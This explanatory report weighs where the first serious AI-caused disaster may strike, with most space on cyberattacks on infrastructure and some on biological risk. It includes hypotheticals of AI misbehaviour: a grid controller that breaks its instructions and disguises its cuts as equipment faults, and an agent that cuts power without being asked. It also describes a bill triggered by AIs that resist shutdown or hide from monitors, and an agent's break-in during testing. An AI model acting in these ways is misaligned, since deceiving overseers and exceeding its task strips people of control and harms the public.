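# Where the first serious AI-caused disaster is expected to strike

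## What counts as a serious AI-caused disaster

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, sort military targets, trade on financial markets and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Many researchers, AI companies, governments and financial authorities think one of these uses could play a large part in a disaster, but they disagree about which. Some expect a cyberattack on power or water supplies, while others expect a biological attack, a military error or a market failure. Others worry most about accidents in the software that runs physical equipment, or about agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line) that act against their instructions.

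Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much a language model helps someone who wants to make a weapon, and some is about definitions. Some authors would call an event that kills twelve people a serious disaster, and others would not. Small events are more frequent than large ones, so a low threshold makes the first disaster more likely to be a kind of harm that usually happens on a small scale. "Caused" is just as hard to define. If criminals use a chatbot to polish an email and then black out a city, they have used AI, but few people would call the blackout AI-caused.

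### How large is "serious"

The most widely copied threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, which requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage and losses.

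An earlier draft of California's bill set the bar at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis has the final figure of 50. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also started with a bar of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The rewritten bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's figures and nearly all of its wording. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

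A proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats the same numbers, so three texts now share one threshold. This probably reflects copying more than independent agreement. The federal proposal grew out of a June 2026 draft whose sections on AI developers borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's legislators gave no reason for the number 50 in the findings that open their statute.

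A second federal proposal sets a much lower threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". One kind is conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damages. A system that interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism also qualifies, even if it harms no one. The lower threshold suits the bill's purpose because an emergency power is of little use if officials must wait for a catastrophe before using it. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

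Researchers use higher thresholds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over five years, on a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Text | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident; one of three listed kinds of model conduct |
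| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Same | Same | Same, with help in making cyber weapons added to the list |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | At least 10 deaths | At least $100 million in economic damages | Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing |
| Saeri and colleagues, "substantial" | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Harm over five years |
| Saeri and colleagues, "severe" | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Harm over five years |
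| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Harm over five years |

An event that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but reach only the middle level of the experts' scale, while one that caused $2 billion in losses would reach the next level up. The experts' scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The gap appeared after a pilot test, when the researchers raised the top threshold from $10 billion, reasoning that some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That reasoning fits harm that builds up across thousands of separate frauds and break-ins, whereas the state laws concern single incidents. An expert who expects cybercrime losses to be "catastrophic" on this scale may therefore not be predicting any single disaster.

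The conditions in the last column matter as much as the numbers. Under SB 53, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count, and neither does a fall in the value of shares. The law also covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The definition would therefore exclude a stock-market crash set off by trading systems, at almost any size, and a lawful American airstrike on the wrong building. It would usually also exclude a control system that misreads a sensor and wrecks a power station. Using California's definition to predict the first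 disaster rules out about half of the candidates.

The Kill Switch Act also has a gap. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill exempts structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The testing exemption might not apply once an agent is inside another company's computers, since the bill's definition of red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws) requires "a controlled environment". However, the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and the limit to systems offered to others would still apply.

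This report uses California's thresholds without its exclusions. It defines a serious AI disaster as a single event, with AI as a substantial cause, that kills at least about 50 people or costs at least about $1 billion. The cost includes lost business and market losses as well as property damage, because otherwise a financial disaster could not count as the first serious disaster. The thresholds are approximate because death tolls and damage estimates are rarely exact.

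### Three tests of "AI-caused"

The least demanding test is whether AI made the event more likely or larger. California's "materially contribute" standard is a version of it. Researchers who study weapons and hacking measure something similar called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Almost anything passes this test, because once most criminals, soldiers and engineers use AI for part of their work, it will have made some small difference to most disasters.

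A stricter test is whether the event would have happened without AI. Lawyers call this but-for causation, and it is hard to apply to a single case. Suppose that attackers would black out a large city twice in a century without AI and three times with it. One of the three blackouts would then be due to AI, but investigators couldn't tell which one from the rates alone. AI would have to more than double the rate before any given blackout was more likely than not to pass the test. Investigators can do better where they have evidence about the particular attackers, such as records of what they had tried and failed to do on their own. SB 53 includes a small part of this test, since it excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form without an AI model.

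The useful test is whether the event would have happened at roughly the same time without AI. A gang that uses AI to black out a city in 2027 might have managed it without AI in 2030. AI would then have made little difference over the long run, but those three years could change which disaster comes first.

The strongest test is whether an AI system itself chose the harmful act, with no person ordering or approving it. SB 53 gets at this with the phrase "no meaningful human oversight", in which "meaningful" is the hardest part to judge. In decision support, for example, AI sorts information or proposes actions for a human to approve. If an officer approves a proposed target after ten seconds, a human formally made the choice, but the oversight may not have been meaningful.

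Meeting the strongest test also does not guarantee meeting the other two. An AI system in charge of a power grid might choose to cut off a district that human operators would have cut off anyway, so the outage would have happened without it. The system might also choose an act without choosing the harm, for example if it opens a switch because of a false reading. Whether a harmful choice shows misalignment is a separate question.

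The working definition requires AI to be a "substantial cause" of the event, a standard between the first two tests. AI must account for a large part of the event's likelihood or size, even if a slower or smaller version could have happened without it.

### Four routes to harm

Several taxonomies classify AI harms by how they came about. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse covers only the last step before the harm. They added structural causes, meaning the ways technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, has four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across most mental work.) The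 four routes in this report closely follow those categories.

A hypothetical example shows how they differ. An electricity company has put an AI system in charge of its grid, with the power to move electricity between lines and disconnect districts.

- **Misuse** is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. An engineer with a grudge tells the system that a drill is under way and instructs it to disconnect the city.
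- **An accident** is harm that nobody intended, from an AI system's error or from the way people deployed it. A faulty sensor reports an overheating line as cool. The system sends more power through it, the line fails, and its neighbours fail under the extra load.
- **Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want, and does so competently. The company trained the system to keep the total hours of outage low. On hot days the system finds that it can protect that total by cutting off one poor district early, which its instructions forbid, and it logs the cuts as equipment faults.
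- **Structural failure** is harm that arises from many systems or actors interacting, with no single one at fault. Six neighbouring companies use similar systems. When the price of reserve power jumps, each system sensibly draws on the same cable from abroad, and together they overload it.

Authors define these categories slightly differently. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's wishes, which would exclude an army doing harm with a system its supplier built for that purpose. This report counts all deliberate harm as misuse, regardless of who approved it. Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes covers harm that an AI system does without knowing it. This report's "accident" category also includes harm that results when a manager gives a system a job it cannot do.

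All four blackouts belong to the same domain, meaning the area in which the harm occurs. Their domain is software and control systems, and the others are cyber, biological, military, financial and autonomous agents. A disaster's domain does not determine its route, since a grid controller could cause a blackout either because someone attacked it or because it failed by itself. Likewise, a biological disaster could start with a terrorist or with a laboratory system that mislabels a live sample. Some combinations of domain and route are much more likely than others. Most people who fear a biological disaster are thinking of misuse, while most who fear a financial one are thinking of structural failure.

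Surveys do not always separate the domain of a disaster from the route to it. In the scheme that Saeri and colleagues used, "weapons and cyberattacks" requires a human who deliberately uses AI to do harm, so the route is always misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from much the same abilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. A high rank for either one is therefore weak evidence about which domain the first disaster will strike.

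### One blackout under two bars and three tests

In another invented case, a criminal gang breaks into the control network of a regional grid in January and disconnects eleven substations. Two million people lose power for four days, and 64 die, most of them from cold or from the fumes of generators run indoors. Burst pipes and ruined equipment cost $300 million, and lost business costs another $1.4 billion. Police learn from the gang's records that its members had tried for a year to get from the company's office network into its operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, and had failed. Then they bought access to an AI agent, which found a way across in two days. The gang chose the date and the substations and told the agent to go ahead.

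Ten months earlier, a different gang had locked the computers of a hospital chain. Fourteen patients died and the chain lost $150 million. The gang had carried out such attacks by hand for years, and AI let it hit ten hospitals that night instead of eight.

Was the blackout the first serious AI-caused disaster?

| Bar | AI made it more likely or larger | It would not have happened without AI | An AI system chose the act |
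|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths or $100 million | No, the hospital attack was | Yes | No, it does not count |
| 50 deaths or $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No, it does not count |

The table uses only the numbers in the laws, which also differ in their other conditions. California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Criminals were overseeing this agent, so the blackout probably falls outside the law. It probably falls under the FRONTIER Act, which has the same numbers but also covers help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. If nobody had died, the type of loss would have mattered too. The $300 million in physical damage is well short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and lost business is not obviously "property". The total loss would still have been 17 times the Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in economic damages.

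Suppose instead that the gang had told the agent only to steal customer records, and the agent had chosen to cut the power to keep the company's security staff busy. The blackout would then pass the strongest test and come first in five of the six boxes. The route would combine misuse, since the gang intended the theft, with misalignment, since nobody had asked for the blackout.

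## The case that a cyberattack on infrastructure comes first

Many people at AI companies expect the first disaster to look something like the invented blackout. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for public anger after an AI catastrophe, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, so between April and October 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

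Hackers already break into companies every day, and banks, power plants and water utilities run on software full of mistakes. People who expect a cyberattack first argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the damage, and that AI is ending the shortage. Starting an epidemic requires growing a pathogen in a laboratory, and a military error requires an army in action, but a cyberattack requires little more than a computer and a target with a flaw. Attackers can also try many times. Greig's *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts to break in during 2026 but lost billions of dollars to another one.

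### What the insiders expect

For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) talked to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, including both AI enthusiasts and fierce critics. All of them expected attacks on companies and critical infrastructure to be constant and highly disruptive over the following 18 months. Most top AI and government leaders expected at least small strikes and feared much larger ones. In the best case they described, the public would occasionally lose access to banks or air travel for a day. They agreed on frequent disruption, which falls well short of an event that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion. VandeHei and Allen wrote that they did not intend the column as a forecast.

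Some of these leaders have something to sell. Horacio Rozanski, who urged everyone to take as many precautions as possible now, runs Booz Allen, a contractor whose business includes cybersecurity. AI executives, by contrast, expect the event to turn the public against them. Few companies would invent a disaster they would be blamed for, so their forecast probably reflects what they believe. They could still be wrong, and Curi found that they also want to influence the laws Congress would turn to afterwards.

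For *The Big One*, Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale is coming, perhaps in one year or perhaps in five. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expects it to hit a few targets or one industry, because attackers would waste their best tools by using them on everything. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), pointed out that foreign governments know the United States would retaliate, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. He worried that a government that had deliberately broken into a food or water system could lose control of an AI agent there and accidentally cause an outage. The experts tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

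Only one of these forecasts comes with a probability. Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that their employer, Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, was managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. An investor's planning number is not quite a forecast. A fund that would lose heavily in a crisis may sensibly plan for a higher chance than it believes, and one that has already bought protection may have a reason to publicize the risk, because it profits when other investors start to worry. But Bridgewater loses money when it is wrong, unlike most people who make predictions to journalists.

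An "economically destabilizing" attack also seems to require much more than $1 billion in damage. Binance lost several times that amount in October 2026 with no visible effect on the wider economy. If the chance of a destabilizing attack is one in three, the chance of a cyberattack that costs at least $1 billion must be higher, perhaps a lot higher.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made a more cautious prediction. It considers a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware highly likely by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026). (Ransomware locks up a victim's computers until the victim pays.) The forecast doesn't specify a minimum size for the attack, so one on a small water company would presumably count.

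### How a software flaw becomes a disaster

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the computer that runs it. Finding these flaws used to take rare skill. AI models that write software well are also good at finding flaws, and they can check far more code than any person. Wilson reported in *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Financial Times, 2026) that American researchers used OpenAI and Google models in August 2026 to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

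More than 100,000 new software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. At that rate, attackers have exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws recorded so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

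Attar and Habib found a similar doubling in "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. They say it began when the first open-source models with serious hacking ability were released in the summer of 2026. Some of the rise in both counts may come from defenders looking harder and noticing attacks they would have missed before.

Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, because somebody has to write the fix and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Publishing a fix for open-source software also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts the organisations slowest to install it in more danger than before. Attar and Habib put the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation at 11 days, down from a month. Much of the internet depends on software that volunteers and nonprofits maintain with very little money. When VulnCheck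 reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found, it counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%. Rushing fixes can also cause failures, and US officials blamed hurried updates for several large outages in November 2026.

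AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Glasswing programme and similar ones at OpenAI and Google let trusted partners use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* reports that an open letter with more than 100 signatories warned of a "limited window" for this work. Attar and Habib think the window is already closing. They describe the time between Glasswing's launch and the summer's open-source models as a one-time gift, and add that developers are using AI to write millions of lines of new code that contains new flaws.

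The points above are reasons to expect more break-ins, but a disaster has to be a single event. Shared software could turn many break-ins into one event, because a flaw in a widely used product exposes all its users at once.

An attack on a power station or a water plant can hurt people who have never used the operator's computers. Attacks on the equipment that runs such sites, known as operational technology, used to require rare knowledge and months of planning. For the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, Wilson writes, the United States and Israel built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuges to test their malware. Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) reports Markus Mueller, of the infrastructure security firm Nozomi Networks, as saying that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals. A language model that can draw on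 those manuals shortens the work considerably. The experts Wilson interviewed thought this was the biggest shift so far in the balance between attackers and defenders.

### What a worm could cost

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, tried to estimate the cost of one version of this chain. They studied worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and considered only those that encrypt, corrupt or wipe data.

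Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful hacking tools developed by the NSA that April, and attackers used them in both worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it still did severe damage around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst plausible versions would have cost around $100 billion.

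The best single argument for expecting a cyber disaster first is probably that attacks large enough to count as a serious disaster happened before modern language models existed, and AI only has to make them easier to repeat.

The 2017 leak also suggests that a lack of tools had been holding attackers back, since they produced two record-breaking worms within weeks of getting the NSA's. Halstead and Righetti call tools of this kind "elite exploits", meaning that they work on widely used software, give the attacker deep remote control of a machine, and spread without anyone clicking on anything. They and the experts they consulted broadly agreed that making an elite exploit is much harder than everything else involved in building a worm, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. Willing attackers seem less scarce than elite exploits. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released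 worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines, and they mostly stopped when security improved.

Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk by splitting it into the number of attackers able to build a worm, their willingness to release one, and the damage it would do. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents considered a baseline scenario in which AI stopped improving, and a second in which anyone could download an AI model without safeguards. That model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit.

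The results are expected damages, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 10% yearly chance of a $50 billion worm counts as $5 billion a year, although no such worm would appear in most years. In Halstead and Righetti's risk model, the AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm alone. They also asked respondents directly about all worms in 2026. In the AI scenario, the median estimates of total damage were two to five times higher, reaching tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled.

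These numbers have a wide margin of error, since only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and the study asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude. History suggests that the respondents may have been somewhat pessimistic even before they considered AI. Their forecast that damage will rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year, implies a baseline of several billion. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $1.2 billion a year over the nine years from 2017 to 2025, and starting the count in 2017 inflates even that average. Presumably the respondents gave real weight to the $100 billion cases, which is reasonable but hard to check.

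The estimates also depend on a condition that AI had not met when Halstead and Righetti wrote. The median expert expected AI to meet it in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both answers came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws that the company restricted access to it in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the condition. Attar and Habib think hacking ability with open-source models has since reached "dangerous levels". But the GovAI condition concerns what ordinary hackers can achieve in three months, which a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure.

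Respondents also thought a four-month head start for defenders would reduce the risk, though several doubted it would be enough. The actual head start, from April to the summer, was at most four months.

### The attacks of 2026

Security professionals called the autumn's run of incidents "Black October". Attar and Habib built their own database from company filings, public disclosures and press coverage, and found that both the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI had risen steeply. Companies and journalists also report more incidents when they are more attentive to AI, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

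The attacks on supermarket freezers got the most attention. In October, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at shops in France, and the Paris prosecutor counted around 700 victims, according to Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026). On November 2 the same thing happened to more than 50 shops in Belgium and smaller numbers in several other countries. One Swedish supermarket found its freezers set to 50 degrees Celsius. The spoiled food cost millions of dollars, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), so the damage would have needed to be hundreds of times larger to reach $1 billion. NCSC officials said the attackers probably didn't need advanced AI, because the equipment was old and its weaknesses were well known. Some of the French controllers still had their default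 passwords.

The attacks on American water utilities came closer to endangering people. In July, hackers knocked out industrial controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some utilities switched to running their plants by hand and told residents to boil their water, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks* (Kovacs, 2026) links the attacks to Iran and reports that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, later counted about 100 targets.

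In August the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools against a common make of industrial controller, according to Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026). Sabin notes that the same type of device played a key role in the water attacks. The warning is good evidence that the attackers were using AI by August, but weaker evidence that they used it in July, because the agencies did not name the hackers and described them as scouting targets and building up their capabilities.

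Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days around the same time. The shutdown did not affect the national supply, and whether AI played a part is unknown.

AI's role is clearest in the South Korean bank breaches. Curi reports, citing the security firm CrowdStrike, that a hacker from China used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to attack financial organisations and stole data on tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help find places to sell the data. AI seems to have let one person do what might once have taken a small team, but a data theft of this size causes far less than $1 billion in harm.

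In late October, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the Binance exchange. Other platforms helped freeze about $2.85 billion of it, leaving a loss of around $3.5 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. On cost alone, the theft was a serious disaster by the standard used here, though the money was transferred rather than destroyed.

AI's role in the theft is much less clear. Greig's account of Binance's own investigation mentions AI twice. An engineer downloaded malicious software in June while trying to install a popular AI coding tool, and the hackers later compromised some of Binance's internal AI tools. Neither incident shows that the hackers used AI themselves.

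The Binance thieves may well have used AI. They moved the money in as little as 20 minutes, Sabin reported in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (2026), and Eric Jardine of the analysis firm Chainalysis told her that a computer must have approved the transfers. But ordinary scripts can do that without AI. The thieves more plausibly used AI to deceive people, since the decisive step was a fake job interview. Pindrop, a security company, says that North Koreans submitted one in 47 job applications to its customers in 2026, up from one in 343 the year before, and its chief executive attributes the rise to AI tools. But those North Koreans posed as applicants, while the Binance thieves posed as recruiters. The same group had stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025 with similar methods. It could therefore already carry out billion-dollar thefts, so to blame AI for this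 one, we would need evidence that AI explains why it was four times as large or why it happened when it did.

| Attack | Harm | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| European freezers, October and November | Spoiled food worth millions of dollars | Probably not needed |
| US water utilities, July onwards | About 100 targets, some boil-water notices | Hackers aimed AI-generated tools at the same type of controller |
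| British power plant, summer | Four-day shutdown, no effect on national supply | Unknown |
| South Korean banks | Theft of data on tens of thousands of customers | One hacker used several AI models |
| Binance, October | Theft of $6.34 billion, less $2.85 billion frozen | Bait and a point of entry; use by the hackers unproven |

None of these attacks involved both a large loss and a clearly important role for AI. But they show that hackers can reach physical equipment in many places at once, and that a single theft can total several billion dollars.

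### Old methods still work

The sceptics mostly accept that cyberattacks are getting worse, but they doubt that AI is the reason, and some doubt that the worst scenarios deserve so much attention. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, told Wilson that the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most people realise. Like many security professionals, he thinks AI leaders' focus on theoretical catastrophes distracts from AI-assisted crime and warfare already under way. He thinks defenders could win but doesn't expect them to.

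The sceptics' best numbers come from Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of a French telecoms group, which counted about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but Orange found no case in which AI ran the hack. Its head of research, Charl van der Walt, thinks AI is revealing security problems more than causing them.

Orange's count of extortion cases rose from roughly 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, or about 36% a year. The first nine months of 2026 imply about 10,000 for the full year, an increase of about 41%. That is only slightly faster than the earlier trend, and growth should have been much faster if AI had transformed ordinary cybercrime by September.

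Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, told Wilson that criminals won't spend time and money on undiscovered flaws when they can get in by tricking someone out of a password. He thinks hackers mostly use tools like ChatGPT to write better versions of those tricks. The freezer attacks fit his account well. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who argue on similar grounds that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the threat.

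One reply is that "run by AI" is too strict a test. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* could be right without contradicting Orange, because criminals can use AI for part of an attack and run the rest themselves. The gang in the invented blackout did this, and AI was still a substantial cause. But an attack would count as "linked" to AI even if the criminals only used it to polish an email. The share of attacks in which AI made a large difference is probably somewhere between none and 84%, a range too wide to be much help.

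Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, accepts the point about old methods but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that AI has not invented new ways to attack, but that it lets hackers find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale. If a default password is enough to ruin the stock of hundreds of shops, AI only needs to run simple attacks cheaply and continuously. This is a good argument for expecting more attacks. But Horne himself describes the most serious short-term risk as a huge rise in the number of incidents, and many incidents don't add up to one disaster unless the targets share a weakness or somebody attacks them together.

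The sceptics' evidence is also limited because Orange's count ends in September, only a few months after the first open-source models that Attar and Habib consider truly capable of hacking came out. Attar and Habib agree that humans still direct the attacks, but they expect this to change soon. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the next year.

Hutchins makes an exception for the most advanced governments. He suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their best tools, which outsiders see only when somebody uses them. Average cases reveal little about such attackers, who could easily cause a disaster. But they also need AI least. If one of them blacked out a city, it could perhaps have done so without AI, so the event might not count as AI-caused. A lone hacker, by contrast, may rely on AI for nearly everything and still do only modest damage, as in South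 Korea.

The case for an AI-caused cyber disaster therefore depends heavily on mid-tier attackers, such as capable criminal gangs and hackers working for countries like Iran and North Korea. These groups have shown they are willing to attack, and AI could plausibly give them abilities they lack. But the expert evidence is weakest for this group, because the capabilities of mid-tier attackers and the willingness of governments were among the points on which GovAI's respondents disagreed most.

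The first serious cyber disaster is much more likely to qualify by causing over $1 billion in losses than by killing 50 people. Criminals and North Korea want money and gain little from killing people, and a theft or a worm can cause losses that large within a few hours. A cyberattack could also kill 50 people, most likely through a long power outage or by disabling hospitals, but the water attacks show how utilities can limit the harm by returning to manual operation. The disaster may not look like an AI disaster at first. The Binance hackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so even a very large loss can leave investigators with little evidence of what AI did.

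## The case that the first mass-casualty disaster is biological

One successful release of a contagious pathogen could kill thousands of people, or far more, because it spreads from person to person with no further effort from the attacker. A cyberattack can cost billions of dollars without killing anyone, so people who measure disasters in deaths have a reason to look at biology first. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls biology by far the area he worries about most. He also expects AI-led cyberattacks to become an unprecedented threat to computer systems, but he thinks they are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have some hope of keeping up. The attacker has the advantage in biology because a disease spreads on its own, while governments have to organise testing, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people.

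Someone can call biology the most dangerous area without predicting that it will produce the first disaster. Amodei thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but he expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years.

### Ability and motive

Amodei's argument builds on an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about 25 years earlier. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and very few people have both. Amodei suspects that the two are negatively correlated. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, while people who want to kill strangers usually lack the skill or the patience. There are rare exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

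AI could break this link by giving skills to people who already have the motive. Amodei worries that models could act like technical support, guiding an average person through weeks or months of work and helping whenever something goes wrong. He is less worried about models reciting facts.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter even if almost nobody wants to commit such an attack. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, nearly 10,000 Americans a year earn PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences. With 30-year careers, that makes about 300,000 working scientists, or roughly 7.5 million years of work in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. If we assume about one attack like the letters for every 7.5 million years of work, and AI gave ten million other people the same ability, there would be about 1.3 such attacks a year, provided these people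 were no more inclined to use it than the scientists. If Amodei is right about the correlation, they would be more inclined to, and the number would be higher.

The calculation rests on a single case, the anthrax letters, which killed five people, a tenth of the threshold for a serious disaster. It also assumes that AI gives its users all the ability of a trained scientist, which is the one assumption researchers have been able to test.

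### The virology test and the 2025 forecast

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in the spring of 2025. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories that scientists were supposed to learn to solve only through years of lab work. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists, which initially shocked the test's makers. But the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the VCT measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not whether a model could help someone carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

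The test is central to the most detailed forecast of AI-enabled biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

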